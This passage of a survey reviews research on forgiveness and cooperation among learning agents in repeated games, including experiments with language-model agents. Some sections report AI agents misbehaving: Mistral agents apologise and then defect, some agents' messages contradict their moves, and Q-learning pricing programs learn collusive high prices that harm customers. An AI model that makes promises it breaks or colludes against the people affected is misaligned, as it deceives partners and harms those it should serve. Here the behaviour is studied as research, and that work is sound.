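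The surviving reciprocators made cooperation more rewarding than defection again. First p rose across the population, and once enough partners had passed the c/b threshold, q rose too. By step 5,800, every agent had p = 0.999, and the average q was 0.41.

Wolfe and Plotkin also switched the learning rates once forgiveness had reached its minimum. The initially varied population still became generous when they gave all its agents the same low rate, and the initially uniform population still ended in defection when they gave its agents varied rates. Variation in learning rates therefore mattered only during the collapse, when it preserved some highly reciprocal agents.

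The last stage was extremely slow. After 25,000 steps, the varied population was still approaching the limit on generosity. To see where it was heading, Wolfe and Plotkin sampled 125 agents, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more steps. The agents came very close to the limit but did not reach it. Defections are rare at that point, and the return on cooperating, b·r2 − c, also shrinks to zero as the partner's reciprocity approaches c/b.

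### A small rise in forgiveness can undo cooperation

Generous tit-for-tat at its limit has p − q equal to c/b. If every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, everyone's reciprocity drops below the threshold and both gradients turn negative. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with a single learning rate cannot return from such a shift, provided the rate is not too large. In their simulation, the population lost all its forgiveness and then stopped cooperating.

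They also shifted random groups of agents by random amounts, in 500 simulations for each kind of population. No agent ever returned to p = 0.999 when all agents shared the same learning rate, but every agent did in all 500 simulations with varied rates.

The proofs cover less than the simulations. One theorem applies once all agents are unforgiving, and it gives one condition on their values of p that guarantees constant defection and another that guarantees tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat result holds only if q stays at its minimum, and Wolfe and Plotkin show that it would not. Neither simulated population met either condition when forgiveness first reached its minimum, although the uniform one met the condition for defection by step 1,900. Another theorem shows that generous tit-for-tat is the only resting point when every agent's p is at its maximum, but it does not show that agents will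 get there. The theorem about failing to return assumes that every agent shifts to the same policy. The evidence that varied learning rates produce cooperation comes only from simulations.

Groups of 10 agents had mixed outcomes under the same settings, while groups of 1,000 almost always had the same outcome. Cooperation was more common at higher ratios of benefit to cost, and at some low ratios no amount of variation was enough to produce it.

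With small random changes to the agents' updates, a large population with a single learning rate also avoided mutual defection, but an isolated pair did not. Wolfe and Plotkin cite a similar contrast in earlier work by McAvoy and colleagues, where pairs of selfish gradient learners typically failed to reach full cooperation, but learners in a large population who rarely met the same partner could reach it.

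### Patience can make learners less tolerant

Pairs can do better with a different learning rule and a policy that takes account of both players' last moves. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, studied pairs that use Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimated values for cooperating and defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It normally makes the move with the higher value, but in 1% of rounds it picks a move at random. After each round, it changes the value of the move it made to

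(1 − α) · old value + α · (payoff + γ · best value in the next round).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ is the discount factor. Ding and colleagues describe a low α as strong memory, although every agent sees only the last round.

Pairs played a donation game with a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2. The table shows how they behaved at four settings.

| α | γ | Behaviour after learning |
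|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Win-stay, lose-shift, with mutual cooperation in most rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | A player who has just been exploited often keeps cooperating; mutual defection, once it starts, tends to last |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Constant defection |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly mutual defection, with some returns to cooperation |

In the second row, the learners tolerate defections that long-sighted learners with a low α would punish. Their partners respond by defecting more often, though not constantly, and cooperation becomes fragile. Ding and colleagues suggest that rising tolerance may be an early sign that cooperation is about to break down.

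Their calculation of where win-stay, lose-shift stops being worthwhile shows how impatience can favour tolerance. Suppose a partner has been alternating between cooperation and defection, and has just defected. If the learner tolerates this, the alternation continues. If it defects once, as win-stay, lose-shift prescribes, this leads to one round of mutual defection and then to steady cooperation.

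| Round after the defection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner tolerates | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Learner retaliates once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that retaliates loses 1 point now but gains 1.2 points in the next round and in every second round after that, so retaliating is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.57. A less patient learner does better by tolerating the exploitation.

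Forgiving a tit-for-tat partner has the opposite timing, with the loss first and the gain later. Agents with a short horizon favour whichever response brings more reward sooner. That depends on what the partner will do next, so a short horizon does not always make agents unforgiving.

The tolerant learners appear only in a narrow range of settings, however. For γ above 0.57, Ding and colleagues predict stable cooperation when α is below 0.2/(1.2 − γ²), and their simulations agree well. At γ = 0.9 the limit on α is about 0.51, so the tolerant pair in the table is almost exactly at that limit. Agents that are both short-sighted and quick to overwrite what they have learned defect. Ding and colleagues argue that agents must be able to predict each other to cooperate, and that preferences become less stable as α rises and γ falls.

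### What trained agents do after a forced deviation

Kasberger and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners at four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95, with each agent able to see the last one, two or three rounds. A lone defector received 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Each agent received 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation, depending on the setup. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each of the 36 combinations.

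Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor and the reward, but its average never exceeded 60%. Memory length had a much smaller effect. In the main experiment, agents that saw two or three rounds cooperated 3 to 7 percentage points less than those that saw one. Across a wider range of learning settings, they cooperated about 1 point more with two rounds of memory and 0.2 points more with three. Longer memory gave agents more room to learn contrition, but most still learned policies that needed only one round.

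Trained agents no longer made random moves, so some of their policies were impossible to tell apart. For example, always cooperate and tit-for-tat look identical until someone defects. Kasberger and colleagues therefore let each trained pair play 50 rounds, overrode one agent's move in three of those rounds, and used the other agent's responses to infer its policy.

Agents almost never learned grim trigger, whose estimated share was at most 0.1%. People in Kasberger and colleagues' laboratory, playing at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 with rewards of 40 and 48, used grim-type strategies 12% to 49% of the time. The agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, or constant defection. The researchers describe the agents as more forgiving than people, but this applies only to those that learned to cooperate, because constant defection, the most common policy in many treatments, includes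 no forgiveness.

Many agents also learned a policy called win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues explain how agents can learn this policy. Two learners that keep defecting receive low payoffs, so their estimated value of defecting may fall below that of cooperating. If they switch to cooperating at about the same time, they both receive the higher reward for mutual cooperation and learn to cooperate after mutual defection.

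A forced defection can make this policy look as good as win-stay, lose-shift. The table shows a pair of players using each policy, with A's move listed first. In both pairs, an experimenter makes A defect in round 3.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC (forced) | DD | CC | CC |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | DC (forced) | DD | CC | DD |
| Win-shift, lose-shift, no override | CC | DD | CC | DD |

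Recovery takes two rounds for both pairs. The last row shows that the win-shift, lose-shift pair would have defected in round 4 anyway. A's defection changed only the payoffs in round 3, so A gained 2 points under the standard payoffs and was not punished. A constant defector would average 3 points a round against this policy, while each member of the pair averages 2. An experimenter who records only recovery time, without the comparison run, would miss this.

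### The price-cutting experiment and its meaning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) made the forced deviation well known in economics with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. The firms cooperate with each other by keeping prices high, which harms their customers, and defect by cutting prices. The programs often learned to charge above competitive prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again, according to Kasberger and colleagues. This looks like a limited punishment followed by forgiveness, learned without instructions to do either.

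Later work disputes how much we can infer from the high prices. Kasberger and colleagues cite several studies in which Q-learners reached cooperative outcomes without any memory of past play. An agent without memory cannot punish a defection or forgive one, so cooperation alone does not show that agents have learned to deter defection. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that high prices can result from incomplete exploration rather than sophisticated strategies.

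The fall and recovery after a forced price cut is better evidence, because it shows a response to the rival's move. But it may still reflect poor training. As random exploration declines, two programs that keep their prices high stop visiting the situations that follow a price cut. Their responses in those situations therefore depend on values they stored much earlier, when the rival was often choosing at random. These responses can return both programs to high prices without being good responses to the rival's current policy. To establish deterrence, a researcher has to show that the program that cut its price earned less than it would have without the cut.

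### More practice with defection

Cooperating agents rarely see a defection, so a natural remedy is to add errors during training. If both players have q = 0.3 and errors lower p from 0.999 to 0.99, the gradient on q rises from 1/300 to 1/30 of the gradient on p. Starting some training games just after a forced defection would give agents the same practice without adding errors to every game.

Kasberger and colleagues tested something close to this by changing how much agents explored. In the main experiment, agents randomly tried each move in each situation about 20 times on average. The researchers also trained agents with 1,000 random trials per move in each situation. The table shows the agents' cooperation rate minus people's, in percentage points, at a discount factor of 0.95 and with two rounds of memory.

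| Reward for mutual cooperation | 20 random trials | 1,000 random trials |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | −23 | −49 |
| 40 | −37 | +14 |
| 48 | −39 | +12 |

With more exploration, cooperation went from far behind to ahead when the reward was 40 or 48, but fell further when the reward was 32. Exploration also changed how agents cooperated. Among agents with one round of memory, at high discount factors and rewards, win-stay, lose-shift became steadily more common as exploration increased, and it was the most frequent type of policy with 100 or more random trials.

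The gradients may explain the mixed result. More practice strengthens the signal about how to respond to defection but doesn't change its sign, so an agent whose partner reciprocates too weakly learns sooner to stop forgiving. Ding and colleagues likewise found that exploration could help or harm cooperation, depending on the pattern of play the pair had settled into.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

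An ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, while an opponent-aware learner considers how its own policy will change what the partner learns. In the donation game, the partner learns to cooperate more if the learner's reciprocity, r1, is above c/b, and less if it is below. The learner benefits when its partner cooperates, so an opponent-aware learner has a reason to become more reciprocal, even if its partner is not yet reciprocal enough for the learner to gain by cooperating.

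This addresses the problem of the wrong sign, but it does not favour forgiveness. A learner can increase p1 − q1 by raising p1 or by lowering q1, and once p1 is close to 1, it can only lower q1. Tit-for-tat, with q = 0, has the strongest effect on what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced the method and reported that two such learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is much better than mutual defection, but under steady noise the pair still has tit-for-tat's feuds.

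The method also needs an explicit model of how the partner learns, and interactions long enough for the partner to learn (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*).

### Building forgiveness into the agent

Lerer and Peysakhovich took a different approach. Their agent learns how to cooperate and how to defect, but its designers decide when it should forgive. They train two policies by having copies of an agent play each other. One policy maximises the agent's own reward, and the other maximises the two players' combined reward. During a game, the agent switches between them in four steps:

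1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by the partner, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from cooperation, and adds this to a running total. To make the estimate, it simulates the game from that point with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative one.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
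4. It then clears the total and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

In the last step, unlike in tit-for-tat, the agent doesn't wait for the partner to cooperate first. This resembles a fixed-length punishment, except that the agent adjusts the length to the size of the offence.

One of their test games, Coins, is played on a five-by-five grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up a coin of any colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Training games ended at random, after 500 moves on average, so the agents had no known last round to exploit. Test games had a fixed length. The table gives average test scores, including those of a grim trigger agent that switched permanently to the selfish policy after any departure from the cooperative one.

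| Agent | Score against a copy | Points lost by facing a selfish partner, compared with being selfish too | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Forgiving | 63 | 16 | +33 |

The forgiving agent cooperated almost fully with a copy of itself, and was the only agent whose partner earned more reward by cooperating than by defecting. It had similar advantages in a version of the video game Pong in which each goal gave the scorer 1 point and took 2 from the opponent.

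Two grim trigger agents scored no better than two selfish ones, even though neither was meant to defect first. A complicated game has many equally cooperative ways to play, and learned policies are only approximate. The grim agent treated any unexpected move as a defection, so it could mistake a cooperative move for a defection, and one such mistake ended cooperation for good. The forgiving agent judged moves by how much the partner gained from them, so harmless differences added little to its running total of those gains. Its threshold let it ignore small errors in the estimate, but also small offences.

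Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a new selfish learner against each fixed agent in Coins. The learner learned to take every coin when its partner was selfish or always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with the forgiving agent, and both players earned more. A fixed partner that reliably punishes defection and then forgives gives a learner an incentive to cooperate, which two untrained learners fail to give each other.

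In an endless game, a constant defector could still exploit the forgiving agent after each punishment ends, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last. They also tried and failed to train a learner against it in Pong. The learner had to give later rewards enough weight for the threat of punishment to matter, but their training algorithm was unstable at that weight.

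## Telling an accident from an attack: inference, apology and compensation

Lerer and Peysakhovich's forgiving agent overlooks small offences because they chose a threshold for it. A player can also decide whether to forgive by estimating how likely it is that the partner meant to defect. The estimate depends on how often moves go wrong, how the partner has behaved so far and what a hostile partner would have done instead. An offender can try to change this estimate with an apology or a payment.

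### The odds after a defection

Suppose a partner is either cooperative and intends to cooperate in every round, or hostile and intends to defect in every round. Each type makes the opposite move by mistake with probability ε. A hostile partner is therefore (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to defect in a given round as a cooperative one, or 19 times as likely when ε = 0.05. By Bayes' rule, each defection then divides the odds that the partner is cooperative by 19, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 19.

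A player who begins 95% sure that the partner is cooperative puts the odds at 19 to 1. If the partner defects in the first round, the odds fall to even. If the partner has cooperated before, the same defection lowers the player's confidence much less.

| Earlier cooperative moves | Odds that the partner is cooperative after one defection | After two defections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
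| 1 | 19 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 361 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 6,859 to 1 | 361 to 1 |

A player using a reactive policy ignores the evidence in the partner's earlier history, and forgives a defection with the same probability q whether the partner has cooperated a hundred times or has only just arrived.

However, a player who assumes that types are fixed will trust a good record too much. After ten cooperative moves, a partner could defect eleven times in a row before the odds that it was cooperative fell to even, so an opponent could build up a record and then exploit it. A more careful player allows for the partner's type changing. Suppose a cooperative partner has a 1% chance of turning permanently hostile before each round. The odds that the partner is still cooperative before the next move then stay below about 94 to 1, however long cooperation has lasted. One defection lowers them to about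 5 to 1, and a second in a row makes the odds about 4 to 1 that the partner is hostile, so this player would behave much like tit-for-two-tats.

In a long game, forgiving can be worthwhile even if the partner is probably hostile. Suppose the cooperative type plays tit-for-tat, the hostile type always defects, and δ is 0.9. Under the standard payoffs, forgiving once instead of continuing with tit-for-tat gains 3.7 points if the defection was a slip and loses 1 point if the partner is hostile. Forgiving is therefore the better choice if the probability of a slip is above about 21%. But this calculation assumes that forgiving doesn't change how the partner plays. A partner who learns that single defections go unpunished may start to defect on purpose, so even a player who judges intent well needs a way to deter defection.

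### A threshold for several rounds

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, extend the calculation to k defections in h rounds. Let s be the probability that a partner intends to cooperate again after a round of mutual cooperation. The cooperative hypothesis is that the partner intended to cooperate in all h rounds, which has a prior probability of sʰ. The hostile hypothesis takes up the remaining probability, 1 − sʰ, and assumes that the partner intended to defect in all of them. After k defections and h − k cooperative moves, the odds in the partner's favour are

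sʰ/(1 − sʰ) · ((1 − ε)/ε)^(h − 2k).

The player forgives as long as the odds favour the cooperative hypothesis. The largest number of defections she can forgive, k*, is therefore

k* = ½ · [h + ln(sʰ/(1 − sʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)], rounded down.

With a single round, k* reaches 1 when s is at least 1 − ε. The earlier example, with s = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, lies exactly on this boundary, which is why its odds are even.

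With a longer window, the player can forgive more defections, but the partner is less likely to have intended to cooperate throughout. The table uses s = 0.954, 0.907 and 0.761 for the three error rates, the values that simulated agents had learned after 500 rounds against copies of themselves. Each cell gives k*, followed by sʰ.

| Rounds considered | 5% errors | 10% errors | 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
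| 1 | 1; 95% | 1; 91% | 0; 76% |
| 5 | 2; 79% | 2; 61% | 2; 26% |
| 10 | 5; 62% | 4; 38% | 4; 7% |

Excusing five defections in ten rounds is very generous at a 5% error rate, since a cooperative partner would defect by accident that often in fewer than one window in 10,000. The rule excuses them because its only alternative hypothesis is a partner who intended ten defections, and five accidental cooperations are just as unlikely as five accidental defections. A partner who deliberately alternates fits neither hypothesis, but the rule would excuse this partner too, and a player who always cooperates would lose 1.5 points a round as a result.

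Mahadew and Shock argue that the two-way test loses nothing where cooperation survives, because rational play tends towards either steady cooperation or steady defection. But if the partner's intention can vary from round to round, the limit for five rounds with a 5% error rate falls from two defections to one.

### Agents that infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock tested inference in simulations with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. One agent treated the partner's intentions as hidden and knew the error rate. A comparison agent assumed that every observed move was intended. Both learned the partner's policy during play and used active inference, choosing moves partly for their payoff and partly for what the moves would teach them about the partner. The researchers ran 30 matches of 5,000 rounds for each condition.

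Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did slightly better. In shorter tuning runs with the settings the researchers later selected, it reached mutual cooperation in 82% of rounds at a 5% error rate, compared with 80% for the other agent. At a 10% error rate, the figures were 63% and 57%. Inference may not account for the whole difference, because only one agent knew the error rate, as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit the partner's willingness to return to cooperation.

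When two copies of the inferring agent met, they cooperated in 80% of rounds at an error rate of 5%, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. They were planning five rounds ahead, and k* for five rounds was 2 at all three error rates. They could still tell a few slips from sustained hostility, but sustained cooperation became less likely as errors increased. Once an agent concluded that its partner was hostile, it began to defect on purpose. The partner correctly recognised that this was intentional and retaliated, and both agents learned to expect less cooperation.

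Mahadew and Shock attribute this collapse to accurate inference by both sides, but their other results show that it also depends on the agents' initial beliefs and how quickly they revise them. At a 15% error rate, agents that initially expected reciprocity cooperated with each other in 71% of rounds. Even two players who always intended to cooperate would both do so in only 72% of rounds, because some of their moves would go wrong.

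How often agents updated their model of their partner had an even larger effect at low noise. In the tuning runs with a 5% error rate, pairs that planned five rounds ahead cooperated in 82% of rounds if they updated every 50 rounds, and in 16% if they updated every five. Ding and colleagues also found stable cooperation among agents that learned slowly.

Inference also can't replace planning far enough ahead. Even without errors, an agent that planned one round ahead almost never reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. When it planned three rounds ahead and updated at the same rate as the selected agent, it reached mutual cooperation in 95% of rounds.

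### Regaining confidence in a partner

A player with several partners has to judge each one separately. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent playing a trust game with four partners. In each round, the agent chose a partner and invested between 0 and 5 points. If the partner cooperated, the agent gained half a point for each point invested. If the partner defected, it lost the investment.

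The agent had beliefs about each partner's type and attitude, and separately tracked its confidence in those beliefs. Confidence rose when the agent had given the partner's actual response a probability above one half, and fell when that probability was below one half. A predictably hostile partner could therefore raise confidence as much as a predictably friendly one. Higher confidence made the agent commit more firmly to the choices its beliefs favoured.

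The test of forgiveness ran for 200 rounds. One partner began as a trusting cooperator (which cooperates with probability 0.95 in this model), became a hostile exploiter (probability 0.10) in round 81, and became a trusting cooperator again in round 121. The agent did not know this schedule. The table shows how often the agent chose this partner after it changed back, and how many rounds the agent took to return to it.

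| Version of the agent | Share of rounds with the partner after repair | Rounds until return |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58% | 10.3 |
| No confidence measure | 59% | 12.4 |
| High initial confidence, quick to change | 58% | 3.5 |
| High initial confidence, slow to change | 61% | 7.9 |
| Low initial confidence, quick to change | 53% | 14.5 |
| Low initial confidence, slow to change | 68% | 6.7 |

Every version chose the partner far more often than the 25% expected from random choice. The agent without a confidence measure returned about as often as the default, so ordinary belief updating seems to explain most of the recovery. The differences in speed are weak evidence because they come from 20 runs per version, and the averages leave out up to four runs in which the agent never returned.

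The agent was right to withdraw, because this betrayal was a real change that lasted forty rounds. After an accident, however, the partner's policy is unchanged. The simulation still shows an extra difficulty when players can choose their partners. A player who retaliates in a two-player game still sees the partner's next move, but a player who leaves learns nothing more about the partner until she returns.

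### When people can see the intention

People forgive more effectively when they do not have to infer intent. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, ran repeated games in which moves sometimes went wrong, but each player could see what the partner had intended. Players cooperated more than in control games where intentions were hidden, and about as much as in games without such errors.

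Most participants who could see their partner's intentions responded only to those intentions, and they used simpler strategies, with less memory, than participants who could not see them. This helps explain why the volunteers in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment looked back more than one round when moves could go wrong. They were probably trying to work out what their partner had meant. Rand and colleagues report that when cooperation was especially rewarding, some players in the later experiment even forgave attempted defections that had turned out well for them.

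Players usually have to rely on what a partner claims to have intended. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let participants in a noisy game send free messages about their intended moves. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. Players gave up 2 points each time they cooperated. Messages increased cooperation when the partner gained 4 points from it, but reduced cooperation when the partner gained only 3. Arechar and colleagues conclude that free communication helps only when players already have a self-interested reason to cooperate.

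### Why a free apology is weak evidence

An apology is stronger evidence of an accident when deliberate defectors are less likely to apologise. If players who defect by accident always apologise, and players who defect on purpose apologise with probability f, an apology multiplies the odds that the defection was an accident by 1/f. The odds rise tenfold if one deliberate defector in ten apologises, and stay the same if all of them do.

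If a free apology earns forgiveness, any offender has reason to make one, including one who plans to defect again. As partners trust such apologies more, more exploiters will make them, and an apology becomes weaker evidence that the defection was an accident. A free apology can still help two players who both want to resume cooperation but are unsure when to start.

A payment gives deliberate offenders a reason not to apologise. Suppose an offender under the standard payoffs gives the partner g points, and the partner forgives at once. A deliberate defection gains 2 points before the payment, so it is unprofitable if g is above 2. At g = 3, the injured player recovers the 3 points she lost, and the offender finishes the round with 2 points instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation returns in the next round, so the pair loses only 1 point in total.

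None of the rules compared earlier did all of this. Tit-for-two-tats recovered just as fast but rewarded deliberate defection, and contrite tit-for-tat, which makes amends through its moves, took one round longer. Compensation lets the injured player forgive immediately while the offender still loses points. But it requires a way to transfer points and, like contrition, doesn't help after a perception error.

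### The price of a credible apology

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied how large the compensation for a defection has to be. They simulated 100 players in donation games with b = 2, c = 1 and an average length of ten rounds. Before a game, a player could pay 0.25 points to propose an agreement to cooperate in every round. Anyone who defected during the agreement had to pay the partner 4 points, and the agreement ended. The players then followed a reactive rule for the rest of the game. More successful strategies spread by imitation.

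Without apologies, the most successful players cooperated during the agreement and defected for the rest of the game once it broke down. This revenge generally did better than tit-for-tat or refusing to play on, and it led to more cooperation than in games without agreements. But a single mistake could permanently end cooperation.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then allowed an offender to save the agreement by paying the partner g points. When g was below the cost of cooperating, exploiters who defected and apologised in every round took over, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge had supported. When g was between 1 and 4 points, the most successful players cooperated, paid after their own accidental defections and accepted the same payment from others. At a 10% error rate, this strategy remained the most successful up to about 7 points. Above that, the payment was too large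 and revenge took over again.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call the lower limit on compensation a sincerity threshold. Against a cooperator who accepts apologies, a player who always defects and pays compensation g earns b − g a round, while a player who cooperates earns b − c, so defecting is more profitable if g is less than c. In their pairwise analysis, the threshold is slightly higher, at 1.19 points, against exploiters who accept agreements but leave others to pay for proposing them. An apology without compensation made little difference, since accepting one amounts to forgiving without any apology.

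The threshold also held when players could choose how much to pay and how much to demand. Strategies that demanded more than they offered did badly, and the successful payments fell in the same range as before. However, the model assumes that a player who breaks an agreement pays the 4-point penalty. If offenders could leave without paying, they would have less reason to apologise.

Groups face a similar choice between excluding offenders and accepting amends. *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, by Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, describes repeated group games in which members could give up some of their payoff to expel defectors. Cooperators preferred to expel no one, or to do so only briefly, unless expulsion reduced their payoff very little and defectors gave no compensation.

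Experiments with people fit the Bayesian account of apologies. According to Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, Ohtsubo and Watanabe found that costlier apologies conveyed sincerity better and therefore earned forgiveness more often. Fischbacher and Utikal found that apologies work because they help reveal the intention behind an offence.

### Apologies between language models

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested apologies between pairs of agents based on the same language model, which was GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers supplied the outcome of the round for which the agents might apologise in the prompt, for example that the agent had defected and its opponent had cooperated, rather than having the agents play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a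 reason from a list. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both agents made one more move, and the trial ended.

The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the conventional version, each agent received a penalty of 2 points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator received 10 and a lone defector received none. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The researchers ran every combination of outcome, payoff version and model ten times, for 480 trials with free apologies. In another 7,680 trials, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it. A final 480 trials allowed compensation, bringing the total to 8,640 records.

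The table shows how often each agent cooperated on the next move after one agent had defected alone and then apologised. It covers trials with free apologies.

| Model | Offender cooperated | Injured agent cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents nearly always kept to their apology, but the injured agents often defected anyway. They may still have been willing to forgive, since a contrite player also retaliates once before cooperating again, and one follow-up move cannot distinguish a single retaliation from lasting hostility. After mutual defection, when neither agent had exploited the other, both agents cooperated almost every time with these models.

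Claude's apologies were associated with more cooperation. When Claude offenders did not apologise, they cooperated in 41% of trials and their partners in 46%. But the agents chose whether to apologise, so the same features of a trial may have led an offender both to apologise and to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders apologised almost every time, so there is no comparison group for them.

With Mistral, apologising was sometimes associated with less cooperation rather than more. After mutual defection, Mistral agents cooperated in 49% of trials if they had apologised and 94% if they had not. They also apologised after being exploited. In all 30 such trials without an earlier round in the prompt, both agents apologised and then defected.

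Some of these broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and some Claude and Mistral messages recommended Option A as the way to cooperate. An agent that has confused the labels can defect while trying to cooperate. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat the mismatches between messages and moves as evidence of deliberate deception.

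The prompts also presented the defection as the agent's own choice, whereas in an earlier experiment researchers told GPT-4 that its partner could make mistakes. The results are therefore about reconciliation after a defection that seemed deliberate, which should be harder than recovering from a known accident.

### Apologies with compensation

In the final 480 trials, an agent that apologised could add points to its own penalty and take the same number off its partner's. Each model had 30 trials in which it had defected alone. The table shows how often the offender compensated its partner and what happened afterwards.

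| Model | Trials with payment | Average payment | Offender cooperated | Injured agent cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

The strongest sign that compensation helps comes from the trials with Gemini. The offenders cooperated in all 30 trials, whether or not they had paid. The injured agents cooperated in all eight trials with a payment, but in only four of the 22 without one. The payments may have led them to cooperate, but the offenders chose when to pay, and may have done so mainly in a payoff version where the injured agent was more likely to cooperate anyway.

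The other models do not show the same pattern. Claude pairs reached mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without one. GPT-5.5 failed to pay only once and Mistral always paid, so neither has enough trials without a payment for a useful comparison.

Every model's average payment was above the 2 points that a lone defector saved in two of the three payoff versions. By the logic of the sincerity threshold, payments of that size should make repeated defection unprofitable, yet Mistral's partners hardly ever cooperated after receiving one. In the main model by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, an injured player automatically forgives anyone who pays, whereas the language-model agents had to decide whether the payment was a reason to cooperate.

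The agents also gave up less than the word "compensation" implies. Ufeoshi and colleagues showed both agents the adjusted penalties before the last move, but did not count them in any later payoff, and the trial ended after that move.

Pairing each model with itself makes it hard to separate the effect of a payment from the recipient's general willingness to cooperate. In the compensation trials where one agent had exploited the other, injured GPT-5.5 agents defected in two of 60 cases and injured Mistral agents in 59 of 60. To measure the effect of an apology or payment, researchers would have to assign it at random, pair different models and let each pair play several more rounds.

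## Language-model agents after a defection

The apology experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues gave each agent one move after a defection, which is too few to show whether cooperation returns. Language models are well suited to longer tests. When a model is called separately each round, its only information about earlier rounds is the history in its prompt, so an experimenter can start many games from the same history and change a single move.

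### The forced-defection test

With language models, the experimenter forces a defection by writing it into the history that both agents read, after several rounds of mutual cooperation. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter needs many such games, each paired with a twin game without the override. Four measures describe the result:

- Recovery time, as in the earlier comparisons.
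- Durability, such as the share of the ten rounds after recovery in which both agents cooperate.
- Points lost by each agent, compared with the twin game.
- Exploitability, meaning what a partner earns per round by always defecting or by alternating between defection and cooperation, compared with the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

The last measure requires separate games, but without it an experimenter cannot tell forgiveness from indiscriminate cooperation. Two agents that always cooperate would do well on the first three measures, even though any defector could exploit them. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found this weakness in two early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which failed to retaliate even against partners that cooperated less than 30% of the time, according to *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026). In 100-round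 games against a constant defector, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

The experimenter also has to decide what the agents know about the override. If the history records only that an agent chose to defect, neither agent has any sign that it was an accident. Results obtained with that wording may not hold for agents that know moves can go wrong.

### GPT-4 and a partner's single defection

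*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) reports an early version of this test. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. The result held when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options and when they described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

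GPT-4 changed its behavior and returned to cooperation in round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. Akata and colleagues took the idea for this prompt from the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which people overlooked more first defections when they knew that moves could go wrong.

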